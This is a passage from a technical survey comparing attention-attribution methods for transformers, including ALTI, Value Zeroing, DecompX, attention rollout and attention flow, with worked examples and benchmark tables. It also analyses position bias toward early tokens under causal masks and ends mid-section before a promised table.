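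ALTI correctly gives no credit to "to", which moved the sum away from its final value. Its zero for "key" is harder to defend, because without "key" the sum would be (−1, 1). The zero comes from how the Manhattan distance treats overshoot. In each component, a source's credit rises with the amount it supplies in the output's direction, until that amount equals the output's own value. Beyond that point, credit falls at the same rate and reaches zero at twice the output's value. "Key" supplied 2 where the output has 1, so its credit for that component is zero. In a real model, a source is unlikely to overshoot in most of its hundreds of components at once, so overshoot should cancel all of a source's credit less often than in this example.

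The Manhattan distance also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the example by 45 degrees leaves Euclidean lengths and angles unchanged, but then no contribution is closer to the output than the zero vector is, so ALTI's formula divides zero by zero. With Euclidean distance, "cabinets" gets the whole score on any axes. Ferrando and colleagues found that the Manhattan version usually identified important tokens better, particularly in RoBERTa. The benefit of not squaring the few very large components apparently outweighs the dependence on axes.

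ALTI requires only a list of vectors that add up to a known output, so it also works for Mamba layers, whose output can also be written as such a sum.

### Blanking a value vector

Value Zeroing, the method of Mohebbi and colleagues, measures how much source position j contributes to receiving position i within a layer. It sets j's value vector to zero in every head, recomputes the layer's output at i, and scores the contribution as the cosine distance between the new output and the original. The score is 0 if the two outputs point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

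Value Zeroing does not change the keys or queries, so the attention weights stay the same. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the weights, and the result would no longer describe the original forward pass. Value Zeroing also keeps the residual stream intact, so the diagonal of its map measures only what a position gets by attending to itself, not how much of its old vector it keeps.

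Unlike length and ALTI, the method includes the feed-forward network, which cannot bring in information from other tokens but can amplify what one source supplied and suppress what another did. The method needs more computation because the network has to run again for every pair of positions. For a text of 1,000 tokens in a left-to-right model, it runs about 500,000 times per layer.

Applied to the example, without a feed-forward network, blanking gives a third ranking:

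| Source | Contribution | Length | ALTI | Cosine distance after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "to" | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "cabinets" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |

Blanking gives "key" the top score because removing it would turn the sum by 90 degrees. But when two tokens supply the same thing, blanking either one changes little. Suppose a name occurs twice, each occurrence contributes (1, 0), and another word contributes (0, 1). Blanking one occurrence gives a distance of 0.05, and blanking both gives 0.55. Cosine distance also ignores length, so a source that points exactly along the sum scores zero however large it is. This matters little in BERT, because the normalisation that follows discards the length anyway. But in a model that normalises before attention, the length of the residual stream affects how far later additions can turn it.

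No column is correct for every purpose, because how much a contribution matters depends on what later layers read. If a later head reads only the first component, the three tokens supply 2, −1 and 0, but if it reads only the second, "cabinets" supplies everything, which matches ALTI's scores.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the scores on a task where the relevant word is known. Each sentence had a hidden word whose form depended on one visible cue. In "The pictures of Martha [...] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" and not "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time without further training, so it must have been using the cue. In the layer-by-layer comparison, raw attention weights gave the cue less of the total score than random numbers did. Lengths did much better, and Value Zeroing did better still.

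They then trained a simple classifier on the hidden word's vector after each layer to see how easily it could distinguish singular from plural. A good score should be higher for the cue in layers where this information is easier to extract. The rank correlation across layers was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for lengths, 0.10 for raw weights and −0.01 for ALTI. With only 12 layers, the gap between Value Zeroing and lengths is weak evidence, but the gap between those two and raw weights is more convincing.

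### Including the rest of the model

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the length measure from the attention block to most of the layer. A BERT layer normalises twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward network. GlobEnc includes both normalisations and the second residual connection, but omits the direct effect of the feed-forward network because that network is not linear.

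The study added one component at a time and compared the resulting scores with gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the token's input vector and takes the length of the product. Including the residual stream raised the average rank correlation on film reviews from 0.44 to 0.73. Adding the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. The learned scales of the two normalisations explain the drop and recovery. Each has a few extreme values, and where one is unusually large the other tends to be unusually small, so a length measured between the two normalisations reflects a distortion that the second then undoes. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, which suggests that their measure was less sensitive to the distortion.

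*DecompX*, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), splits the vector at every position into one part per input token, carries all the parts through the whole model, and reduces them to numbers only at the end. Attention and normalisation act on the parts as described above. The obstacle in the feed-forward network is the activation function f, which acts on each component separately. For a component with total value z, DecompX replaces f with a straight line through the origin of slope f(z)/z. This multiplies every part by the same slope, so the parts still add up to the true output. The method also divides each bias vector among the parts, giving more to those that are long and aligned with it.

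After the last layer, DecompX passes the parts through the classifier, which gives each input token a positive or negative share of the score for each class. The shares for a class add up to the model's actual score for that class. DecompX therefore shows whether a word supports or opposes a "positive" verdict, which lengths and ALTI cannot show. When the study left out one component at a time, leaving out the classifier hurt the results most, more than leaving out the feed-forward networks. This supports the point that a contribution's importance depends on the component that uses it.

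Shares that add up correctly can still misstate effects. For example, the activation function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a component has parts 4 and −5, the total is −1, so ReLU's output and slope are both 0 and each part gets a share of 0. Without the −5, however, the output would have been 4. Storage is also a limit, because a left-to-right model with 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 components needs about two billion numbers per layer to store the parts.

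*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended the length measure to the feed-forward part of each layer and applied it to both left-to-right models and models trained to fill in hidden words.

### How the measures compared on BERT

Four of these studies tested whole-model scores on BERT, each with a different yardstick. Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from film reviews and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. The GlobEnc study used the correlation with gradient × input on film reviews. Mohebbi and colleagues blanked each input word in the agreement task and correlated the scores with the change in the model's answer. The DecompX study masked the highest-scoring tokens in film reviews and averaged the fall in probability over different amounts of masking. Higher is better in every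 column:

| Score | Fall after removal | Correlation with gradient × input | Correlation with blanking | Fall after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.074 | −0.24 | −0.10 | – |
| Length | – | 0.44 | 0.19 | – |
| Length, with residual stream | – | 0.73 | 0.03 | – |
| Length, with residual stream and first normalisation | 0.134 | −0.21 | −0.08 | – |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.307 |
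| ALTI | 0.317 | – | 0.17 | 0.416 |
| Value Zeroing | – | – | 0.26 | – |
| DecompX | – | – | – | 0.627 |

Every score except DecompX was combined across layers by attention rollout or a variant of it, so a low result may be due to the combining rule. The results also depend heavily on the reference measure. GlobEnc had the highest correlation with gradient × input and almost none with blanking, although the tasks also differed. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that gradients are a poor reference because different versions of them often give conflicting results. Modarressi and colleagues criticise the blanking test for relying on rollout and a naive metric.

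Attention weights come last and ALTI beats GlobEnc in every column that allows the comparison. ALTI seems to succeed mainly because it takes direction into account. A version of ALTI that used ordinary distance differed from the length measure only in comparing each contribution with the output, and its fall after removal was 0.300, against 0.134 for length. Value Zeroing's lead is less secure, because its correlation of 0.26 is low and no column includes both it and DecompX.

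### Value lengths in current models

Two tests from late 2026 found little or no gain from weighting attention by the length of the value vectors. Jin and colleagues correlated their scores with the effects of replacing tokens in small Qwen3 and Llama models. On synthetic tasks, the correlations were 0.52 to 0.63 with plain attention weights and 0.51 to 0.62 with length weighting. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, length weighting lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.57 in one model and from 0.67 to 0.65 in the other. Xu and colleagues predicted which parts of a prompt Qwen3-8B had used, and length weighting did not improve their accuracy.

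These results are compatible with the earlier ones if vector lengths mainly correct the scores of special tokens. In BERT, the length of a projected vector typically differed from its head's average by only about 22%. If two ordinary words have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the first has a vector 22% shorter than average and the second one 22% longer, their scores are 0.234 and 0.122 times the average length, so the first word still ranks higher. Lengths make a large difference for attention sinks, but neither test included the sink in its ranking. Jin and colleagues scored words from the records, filler prose and Wikipedia paragraphs in their prompts, and Xu and colleagues scored text that a program had inserted into the prompt.

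The design of the second test makes a gain even less likely. Xu and colleagues gave a classifier the logarithm of each head's attention to the inserted text, after subtracting that head's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If all the value vectors in a head have about the same length, multiplying by that length adds a constant to the logarithm, and subtracting the average removes it. The classifier could also learn which heads' attention mattered.

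The drop on Wikipedia paragraphs needs another explanation. These models may give rarer words longer vectors, as BERT does. The longer vectors would then raise the scores of all the unusual names and terms in a paragraph, including those unrelated to the question.

Jin and colleagues also replaced the weights with the sensitivity of each block's output to each source, which accounts for everything the block does, but this more complete measure did no better. In the two models tested this way, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.53 and 0.63 for plain weights. Mismeasuring the size of contributions within a layer therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining errors. They may come from how scores are combined across layers, or from what later layers do with the vectors they receive.

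## Combining layers: attention rollout and maximum flow

A map of the last layer's attention links the output to positions in the layer below. Each of those positions already holds a mixture of information from different input words, so the map does not trace the output back to individual words. Brunner and colleagues warn against simply adding up the attention that a position receives in different layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each.

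Abnar and Zuidema saw a related problem in a small classifier. Its attention patterns varied by position only in the first couple of layers, and above the third layer the weights were almost uniform. The classifier may still have relied on some words more than others. If every position already carries information about the subject of the sentence, a head can retrieve that information by averaging over all of them.

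To get back to the input words, we have to follow the attention weights down through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use the same graph and need only the attention weights from one pass through the model, but they combine the graph's routes differently.

### The shared graph

The graph starts from one matrix A per layer, which is the average of the layer's heads. The next step is to add the residual stream. If the heads passed vectors on unchanged, each layer would multiply the sequence by A + I, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of A + I sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

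W = 0.5A + 0.5I.

For the three-token example, W is the same in both layers:

| Receiving position | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

### Two rules for combining routes

Attention rollout treats a weight as a proportion, so a weight of 0.25 means that position 3 gets 25% of its content from position 1. The amount that travels along a route is the product of the weights on its edges, and a token's score is the sum over all its routes. Multiplying the matrices computes this sum. Entry (i, j) of W₂W₁ is Σ_k (W₂)_ik (W₁)_kj, with one term for each position k that a route can pass through between the two layers. For L layers, the rollout is W_L ⋯ W₂W₁, and row i holds the scores of all input tokens for position i.

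Token 1 has three routes to position 3. Staying at position 1 and then moving to position 3 gives 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, going through position 2 gives 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, and moving to position 3 first and then staying there gives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The total is 0.445. Token 2 gets 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.195, and token 3 gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of an edge. It computes the largest amount that can flow from an input token to the receiving position if no edge carries more than its capacity and every position in between passes on exactly what it receives. A route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge. The three routes from token 1 carry 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25, for a total of 0.65. The total is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 for token 2 and 0.60 for token 3.

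With two layers, the routes from a token to a position never share an edge, so their amounts add up. With a third identical layer, token 1 has six routes to position 3. The capacities of their narrowest edges add up to 1.2, but some routes share an edge in the last layer. Three end on the edge from position 3 to itself and could together carry 0.65, but that edge has a capacity of 0.6. Two others share the edge from position 2, which has a capacity of 0.15. With these limits, the maximum flow is 1.0 rather than 1.2.

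| Score for position 3, two layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.445 | 0.195 | 0.360 |
| Maximum flow | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rollout without the identity matrix | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Leaving out the identity matrix almost erases token 3, which can then stay in place only through the weight of 0.2 that position 3 gives itself. Multiplying out the product explains the difference:

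W² = ¼(I + 2A + A²).

The bottom row of the table comes from A² alone, so it covers only routes that pass through attention in both layers. Full rollout also counts routes that use attention in one layer or in neither. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) uses this expansion to split rollout into separate maps by the number of attention layers each route passes through.

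The rollout scores sum to one and can serve as shares. The maximum flows sum to 1.55 because each is computed separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available to one token. They can rank tokens, but token 1's flow of 0.65 is not a 65% share. Over longer routes, rollout reduces token 3's contribution by 40% at every layer, whereas the maximum flow through two consecutive pipes of capacity 0.6 is still 0.6.

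A token's maximum flow is never smaller than its rollout score. Rollout starts with one unit at the receiving position in the top layer and divides it on the way down in the proportions given by W. The amount that reaches each token is its rollout score. No position ever holds more than one unit, so no edge carries more than its weight. Rollout is therefore one permitted flow among many, and attention flow measures the most that could get through.

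### What the calculations cost

Abnar and Zuidema give a time complexity of O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for attention flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The rollout figure is too low for a complete map. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, so the whole product takes O(d·n³). O(d·n²) is correct for a single receiving position, because one can start with that position's row in the top layer and multiply it by each lower layer's matrix in turn, using n² multiplications each time.

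The bound on the number of steps for attention flow is the square of d·n², the number of edges if one ignores the causal mask. For a model with 28 layers and a text of 207 tokens, one row of rollout takes about 1.2 million multiplications and the full map about 250 million, while the bound for flow is about 1.4 trillion steps. Doubling the length of the text multiplies these numbers by 4, 8 and 16 respectively. The bound describes the worst case, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point to newer algorithms whose running time is almost proportional to the size of the graph. Even these need a lot of computation on long inputs.

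### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict from the beginning of a sentence whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It had eight heads per layer and no causal mask, and a special classification token collected the information for the verdict, which was right 96% of the time. On 2,000 test sentences they took the scores that each method gave the input tokens for the classification token and correlated them with the effect of blanking each token:

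| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods clearly beat raw attention. The gap was smaller when measured against gradients, with scores of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. But raw attention from the first of the six layers scored 0.69, so that layer alone did about as well as either method. The classification token may have picked up the subject directly in the first layer, leaving little for rollout or flow to trace.

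The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first layer looks odd because the only change there is the identity matrix. Including it halves the weights of all the other tokens without changing their order, and adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight on itself. The whole fall therefore seems to come from a single token jumping up the ranking. This is possible in short sentences. If the last item in a perfect ranking of ten tokens moves to the top, the Spearman correlation drops from 1 to 0.45.

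The second experiment used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout and flow did better than raw attention, but all three correlations are too low to be much use for finding which words the model relied on.

Abnar and Zuidema also looked at single sentences. In "Mary convinced John of [...] love", BERT had to fill in "his" or "her", and only attention flow pointed to the name that matched BERT's choice. Rollout usually concentrated its scores on a few tokens, while flow spread them over a larger set.

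### What both methods take for granted

Averaging the heads gives a decisive head the same weight as one that has little effect. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a version of RoBERTa that classifies tweets. The model rated "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji cut this to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely class, but attention flow still ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary tokens. When flow was computed separately for each head, some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji.

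The model merges the heads' outputs after every layer, so head 5 in one layer has no special connection to head 5 in the next. Following a single head through the model is therefore not a clean alternative. Abnar and Zuidema suggest selecting a head only in the layer of interest and multiplying its matrix by the ordinary rollout of the layers below.

Rollout's residual share of one half comes from making the rows sum to one, not from measurement, and Ferrando and colleagues count this as a drawback. In measurements on BERT, context contributed less than 20% to a position per layer. In the three-token example, raising the residual share from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the rollout scores of tokens 1, 2 and 3 from 0.445, 0.195 and 0.360 to about 0.19, 0.10 and 0.71, so token 3 overtakes token 1. Rollout includes the residual connections at a fixed strength, so the survey by Mondal and Jagtap is wrong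 to attribute failures on images partly to rollout ignoring them.

Both methods also ignore the value vectors. They therefore overrate attention sinks and miss contributions that cancel, and combining the layers carries these errors upwards. Ferrando and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the multiplication but replacing the attention weights with ALTI's contribution scores. On the verb-number task with BERT, removing the tokens ranked highest by ordinary rollout lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.108 on average, compared with 0.372 for ALTI. The multiplication is evidently less of a problem than the matrices being multiplied. Ordinary rollout scored lowest of the eight methods in all six combinations of model and dataset, including on this task, which is similar to the one where it had performed so well in 2020.

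The feed-forward networks are missing as well, so neither score would change if they amplified or erased what a head had just brought in.

### Later comparisons on classifiers

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared the methods on encoder models that classify reviews and news. They masked the top-ranked 10% to 90% of the tokens in steps and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability, so higher is better:

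| Score | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |

Flow did slightly better than raw attention on four of the five datasets, while rollout did worse than raw attention on four. Rollout also did worse on the same four when the lowest-ranked tokens were masked instead, which should not change the prediction if the scores are good. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht got better results on most datasets by multiplying the capacities by gradients, which makes the flow specific to one prediction.

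Abnar and Zuidema had already suspected that flow benefits from treating the weights less strictly than rollout does. The graph contains so many simplifications that following the weights' proportions strictly does not necessarily make the result more accurate. If one edge weight is twice what it should be, rollout doubles the score of every route that uses the edge, but the maximum flow changes only if the edge was limiting it.

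This looseness matters when someone wants to show that information did arrive. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) used attention flow to investigate why translation models sometimes drop a "not". They computed the flow from the layers that write the translation back to the source words and found nothing that could help detect or repair the errors. They concluded that the errors were not simply caused by a lack of information reaching those layers. Attention flow is weak support for this conclusion, because the attention weights can allow a large flow from "not" even when very little information passes along those paths. Tang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal vectors and found that the vectors contained a lot of information about negation, which is better evidence that the model had encoded the word.

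### Does flow divide the credit fairly?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical reason to prefer attention flow. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It gives each player the average amount they add to the total when the players join in a random order, and it is the only rule that satisfies four plausible fairness conditions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that attention weights cannot be Shapley values but that attention flows are, at least for tokens in the same layer.

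Metzger and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. It assumes that blocking the flow from one token leaves the others' flow unchanged, but flows from different tokens can share limited capacity further up. In the three-token example, the separate flows sum to 1.55, but position 3 can receive only 1 in total when all three tokens send at once, because its row of W sums to one. The Shapley values of the joint flow, which average over the six possible orders, are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40.

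Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also object that a maximum flow is generally not unique. In the example, position 3 can receive its full unit with token 3 supplying anything from 0.2 to 0.6 of it, so the shares depend arbitrarily on which solution the algorithm returns. They add a penalty term that singles out one solution.

Both groups of critics then recover the Shapley property by defining the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of its members' individual flows. Under that definition each token's flow is automatically its Shapley value, and Metzger and colleagues themselves call the correspondence trivial. The payoff being divided is still attention flow, so a fair division of it does not measure how much each token contributed to the model's prediction.

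### Adjusting flow for left-to-right models

Abnar and Zuidema experimented only with models that could attend in both directions. They warned that under a causal mask, attention rollout and maximum flow would both favour the first tokens, and that users should first correct for how many positions each token can reach. Later tests on left-to-right models confirmed the bias. For instance, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* found that the rollout maps of Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B looked much the same for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens.

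Metzger and colleagues built a corrected version of attention flow. Their graph for predicting token n ends at position n − 1, because the model uses the final vector at that position to make the prediction. They require the score to be independent of position, so if every edge had the same capacity c, every input token should score c.

What this requires follows from a result that Jin and colleagues proved later. In a graph with at least two layers and equal capacities, the maximum flow from position s to position t is

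c(t − s + 1).

For each position from s to t, one route moves from s to that position in the first layer, stays there until the last layer, and then moves to t. These routes share no edges, and together they fill every useful edge that leaves the source. The score therefore needs to be divided by the number of routes, t − s + 1.

Metzger and colleagues print the divisor as 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where m is the source position and O is the number of tokens. This simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every source token, so dividing by it cannot change their order. With the graph ending at n − 1, the divisor that meets their requirement is n − m.

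Even the right divisor is a crude correction, because it replaces a bias towards early tokens with one towards late ones. In the three-token example it turns 0.65, 0.30 and 0.60 into 0.22, 0.15 and 0.60. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the last position can receive at most 1, so the first token, whose divisor is 1,000, scores at most 0.001. The last token has a divisor of 1 and scores at least 0.5 because of its own residual edges. The correction assumes equal capacities, but real attention weights get smaller as the number of available tokens grows.

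Metzger and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "My name is John, my profession is" and saw the flow shift heavily towards "profession" when the model predicted "doctor". But the first token still dominated in both GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit threads, whatever the input was. They suggested that DialoGPT might have learned this from the many very short comments on Reddit. An attention sink is a more likely cause, since it would explain the pattern in both models. A divisor that is the same for all tokens would not offset it.

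### Making flow faster

Metzger and colleagues took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds per predicted token to compute the flows for that short prompt on a personal computer, with a model of only 12 layers. They suggest shrinking the graph by skipping inner layers, averaging neighbouring layers, or merging the fragments of a word into one node.

*FlowPrune* uses the max-flow min-cut theorem to choose what to remove more systematically. A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates the source from the target, and the theorem states that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, which is the cut with the smallest total capacity. For token 1 in the example, the minimum cut consists of the edges from position 1 to position 3 in both layers and the edge from position 2 to position 3 in the second layer. Their capacities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, so the maximum flow is 0.65, and increasing the capacity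 of any other edge would not change it. Large parts of a graph may therefore have no effect on the maximum flow, and *FlowPrune* removes insignificant edges and layers that hardly limit the flow before running the slow maximum-flow algorithm.

In tests on the language model LLaMA and on LLaVA, which also takes images, the faster version closely matched the full attention flow calculation, both in the size of the flows and in which tokens ranked highest. The tests used attention flow as the standard, so the faster version shares any errors attention flow makes about the model.

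## Why maps summed over many layers favour early tokens

Under a causal mask, information can only stay at its position or move to a later one. Information from an early token can therefore pass through more intermediate positions to reach the last one than information from a late token, so it has more possible routes. Rollout and maximum flow both add up what all these routes can carry. In a deep model, early tokens have so many more routes that the number of routes can affect the map more than the attention weights do.

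### Counting the routes

A route from source position s to receiving position t has to move forward by t − s positions in total. Each of the L layers can cover any part of that distance, including none of it. The number of ways to divide t − s steps among L layers is

C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For token 1 and position 3 in the three-token example, this gives three routes with two layers and six with three. A token has only one route to its own position, which is to stay there in every layer. In a model with 28 layers, as Jin and colleagues calculate, the previous token has 28 routes to the last position and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷.

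Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, connected this count with over-squashing, a known problem in graph neural networks. These networks pass information along the edges of a graph, and some of it gets lost when many nodes have to send information through a bottleneck. Barbero and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of the final vector at the last position to an input token is at most a constant times a sum over all the token's routes to that position. Each route adds the product of its weights, much as in rollout. The theorem only sets an upper limit, so it allows early tokens more influence but does not show that they have it. It also treats the attention weights as fixed.

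They asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024, for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, or for the first digit of a string of ones starting with a zero. The model found the first digit much more easily. When asked for the last, it began to answer "one" once the string was about 300 digits long. But it did better when they told it to check carefully, or when the string alternated between ones and zeros. The number of routes is the same in all these cases, so it cannot explain the errors on its own.

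### Equal weights

To isolate the effect of the count, Jin and colleagues gave every edge in the graph the same weight c, so any difference between tokens had to come from their positions. They considered rollout, maximum flow and effective resistance. The last treats the graph as an electric circuit in which an edge of weight c is a wire with resistance 1/c, and current can flow only forwards. Parallel wires lower the total resistance. A token's score is the effective conductance, which is 1 divided by the resistance between the token and the receiving position.

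With at least two layers, the scores are:

| Score | Value when every edge has weight c | Increase from 1 to 100 tokens back, with 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | c^L times the number of routes | about 10²⁶-fold |
| Maximum flow | c(t − s + 1) | about 50-fold |
| Effective conductance | between c(t − s + 1)/L and c(t − s + 1) | at least 1.8-fold |

All three favour the more distant token. The result for effective conductance makes precise a conjecture from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) that earlier tokens have lower effective resistance.

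Maximum flow has a limit that holds for any attention weights, equal or not. All flow into position t arrives over the edges of the last layer, and flow from a token at position s can use only the edges that start at positions from s through t, so it cannot exceed the sum of those edges' weights. Moving the source back by one position adds another positive weight to the sum. If every token's flow reaches its limit, attention flow ranks the tokens strictly from earliest to latest, regardless of the text.

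The three-token example gets there with five identical layers:

| Score for position 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, two layers | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Maximum flow, five layers | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Rollout, two layers | 0.445 | 0.195 | 0.360 |
| Rollout, five layers | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The last row of W is 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6. Adding these weights up from the right gives 0.6, 0.75 and 1, which are the five-layer flows. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, Jin and colleagues likewise found that the flow equalled its limit.

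They also cut off the graphs of two 1.7-billion-parameter models after different numbers of layers and correlated each score with closeness to the answer position. A negative correlation means earlier tokens score higher. For rollout, the correlation was 0.59 after two layers and −0.66 at full depth, so rollout favoured recent tokens in the shallow graph and early tokens in the deep one.

### Collapse onto the first token

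Rollout's scores always sum to one, and extra layers shift more of that total towards the beginning of the text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that, in a stack of attention layers without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

The proof depends on two properties of causal attention. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If the query and key matrices remain bounded, the softmax also gives every permitted position a weight of at least some ε > 0. Each additional layer therefore moves at least a fraction ε of the remaining share to the first token. Without the identity matrix, token 1's score for position 3 in the example is 0.50 after one layer, 0.78 after two and 0.91 after three. Such a score is weak evidence about the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from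 in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found that classifiers could not detect a text's topic from the positions that received the most attention.

Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but does not prevent it. A penalty on distance delays it too. Some models use ALiBi, which subtracts m(i − j) from the attention score between positions i and j, so that within one layer the weight falls by a factor of about e^m with each step back. Over several layers, the growing number of routes works against this decay. The product of the route count and the decay is largest at a distance of about

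(L − 1) / (e^m − 1).

With 28 layers, the peak is about 22 tokens back for m = 0.8 and about 257 tokens back for m = 0.1. A rollout map can therefore favour distant tokens even when every layer favours recent ones. RoPE, the rotary position encoding that most current models use, has a similar but weaker effect under the paper's assumptions.

The small attention networks in the same study had to look up a label in a sequence of eight item–label pairs. Deeper networks favoured answers near the beginning even when the training data had no position bias. Accuracy was higher at both ends than in the middle only when the training answers were at both ends, which suggests that training data can contribute to this pattern.

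Large language models do not show the predicted collapse. Their sensitivity to the input is often U-shaped, high at both ends of the text and lower in between. The theorem leaves out the residual stream, which lets a late token's share stay at its position instead of moving to the front. The mismatch between the prediction and the models' behaviour is named as an open problem in the paper that presents the theorem.

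### Measuring the residual share

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out an exact version for untrained models, in which attention is almost uniform. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of a long text. Without residual connections, its influence density after H layers is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!.

By this formula, the first 1% of the text has 1% of the influence after one layer, 32% after four and 90% after eight. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. In a randomly initialised Qwen2-0.5B, the measured sensitivities had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the predictions across positions. After training, sensitivity was still high at both ends of the text, but Chowdhury does not claim that it directly measures how well a model retrieves information.

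For trained models, the strength of the residual stream has to come from measurement. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced rollout's fixed half-and-half mixture with

R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where λ is attention's share in a particular layer. If X is the residual stream entering the layer, U is what attention adds and X′ = X + U is the result, then

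λ = (‖X′‖ + ‖U‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖X′‖).

This is a Shapley value for two players. Attention is credited with the average of the length it has on its own, ‖U‖, and the length it adds to the existing stream, ‖X′‖ − ‖X‖. Dividing that average by the total length, ‖X′‖, gives attention's share, λ. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the addition has length 2. Then λ is 0.17 if the two point the same way, 0.11 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

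Small differences in λ matter because they compound over the layers. With 28 copies of the example's attention matrix and λ = 0.5, rollout gives token 1 more than 99.9% of the total. With λ = 0.05, the three tokens score 0.52, 0.16 and 0.32, which form a small U shape. The causal mask shifts the total towards the first token, while the residual stream keeps part of it at the last. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens also shift it towards the end of the text.

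Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved that whether the collapse occurs depends on the sum of λ over all layers of an infinitely deep model. If the sum is infinite, the first token ends up with all the influence, as it does without residual connections. If it is finite, each later position retains some influence on itself. A constant λ therefore leads to collapse however small it is, but values of λ that shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on do not. The proof again assumes that attention weights have a minimum above zero. Real models have finitely many layers, so the sum mainly indicates how far the collapse has gone. In the two 28-layer examples it is 14 and 1.4.

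They tested the method on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text. For each of the 30 combinations, they computed the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to the input vector at every position and averaged the gradients' lengths over many 256-token texts. They compared the resulting profile with rollout's by Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the weight of one profile must move to turn it into the other. A distance of 1 is the full length of the text.

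The average distance was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured shares. In a text of 256 tokens, a distance of 0.60 means moving the weight about 153 positions, and 0.09 means moving it about 23. Blanking tokens instead of taking gradients gave nearly the same result, with an average distance of 0.10 for the measured shares.

The advantage was less consistent on longer texts. These are the distances for five of the models on Wikipedia articles:

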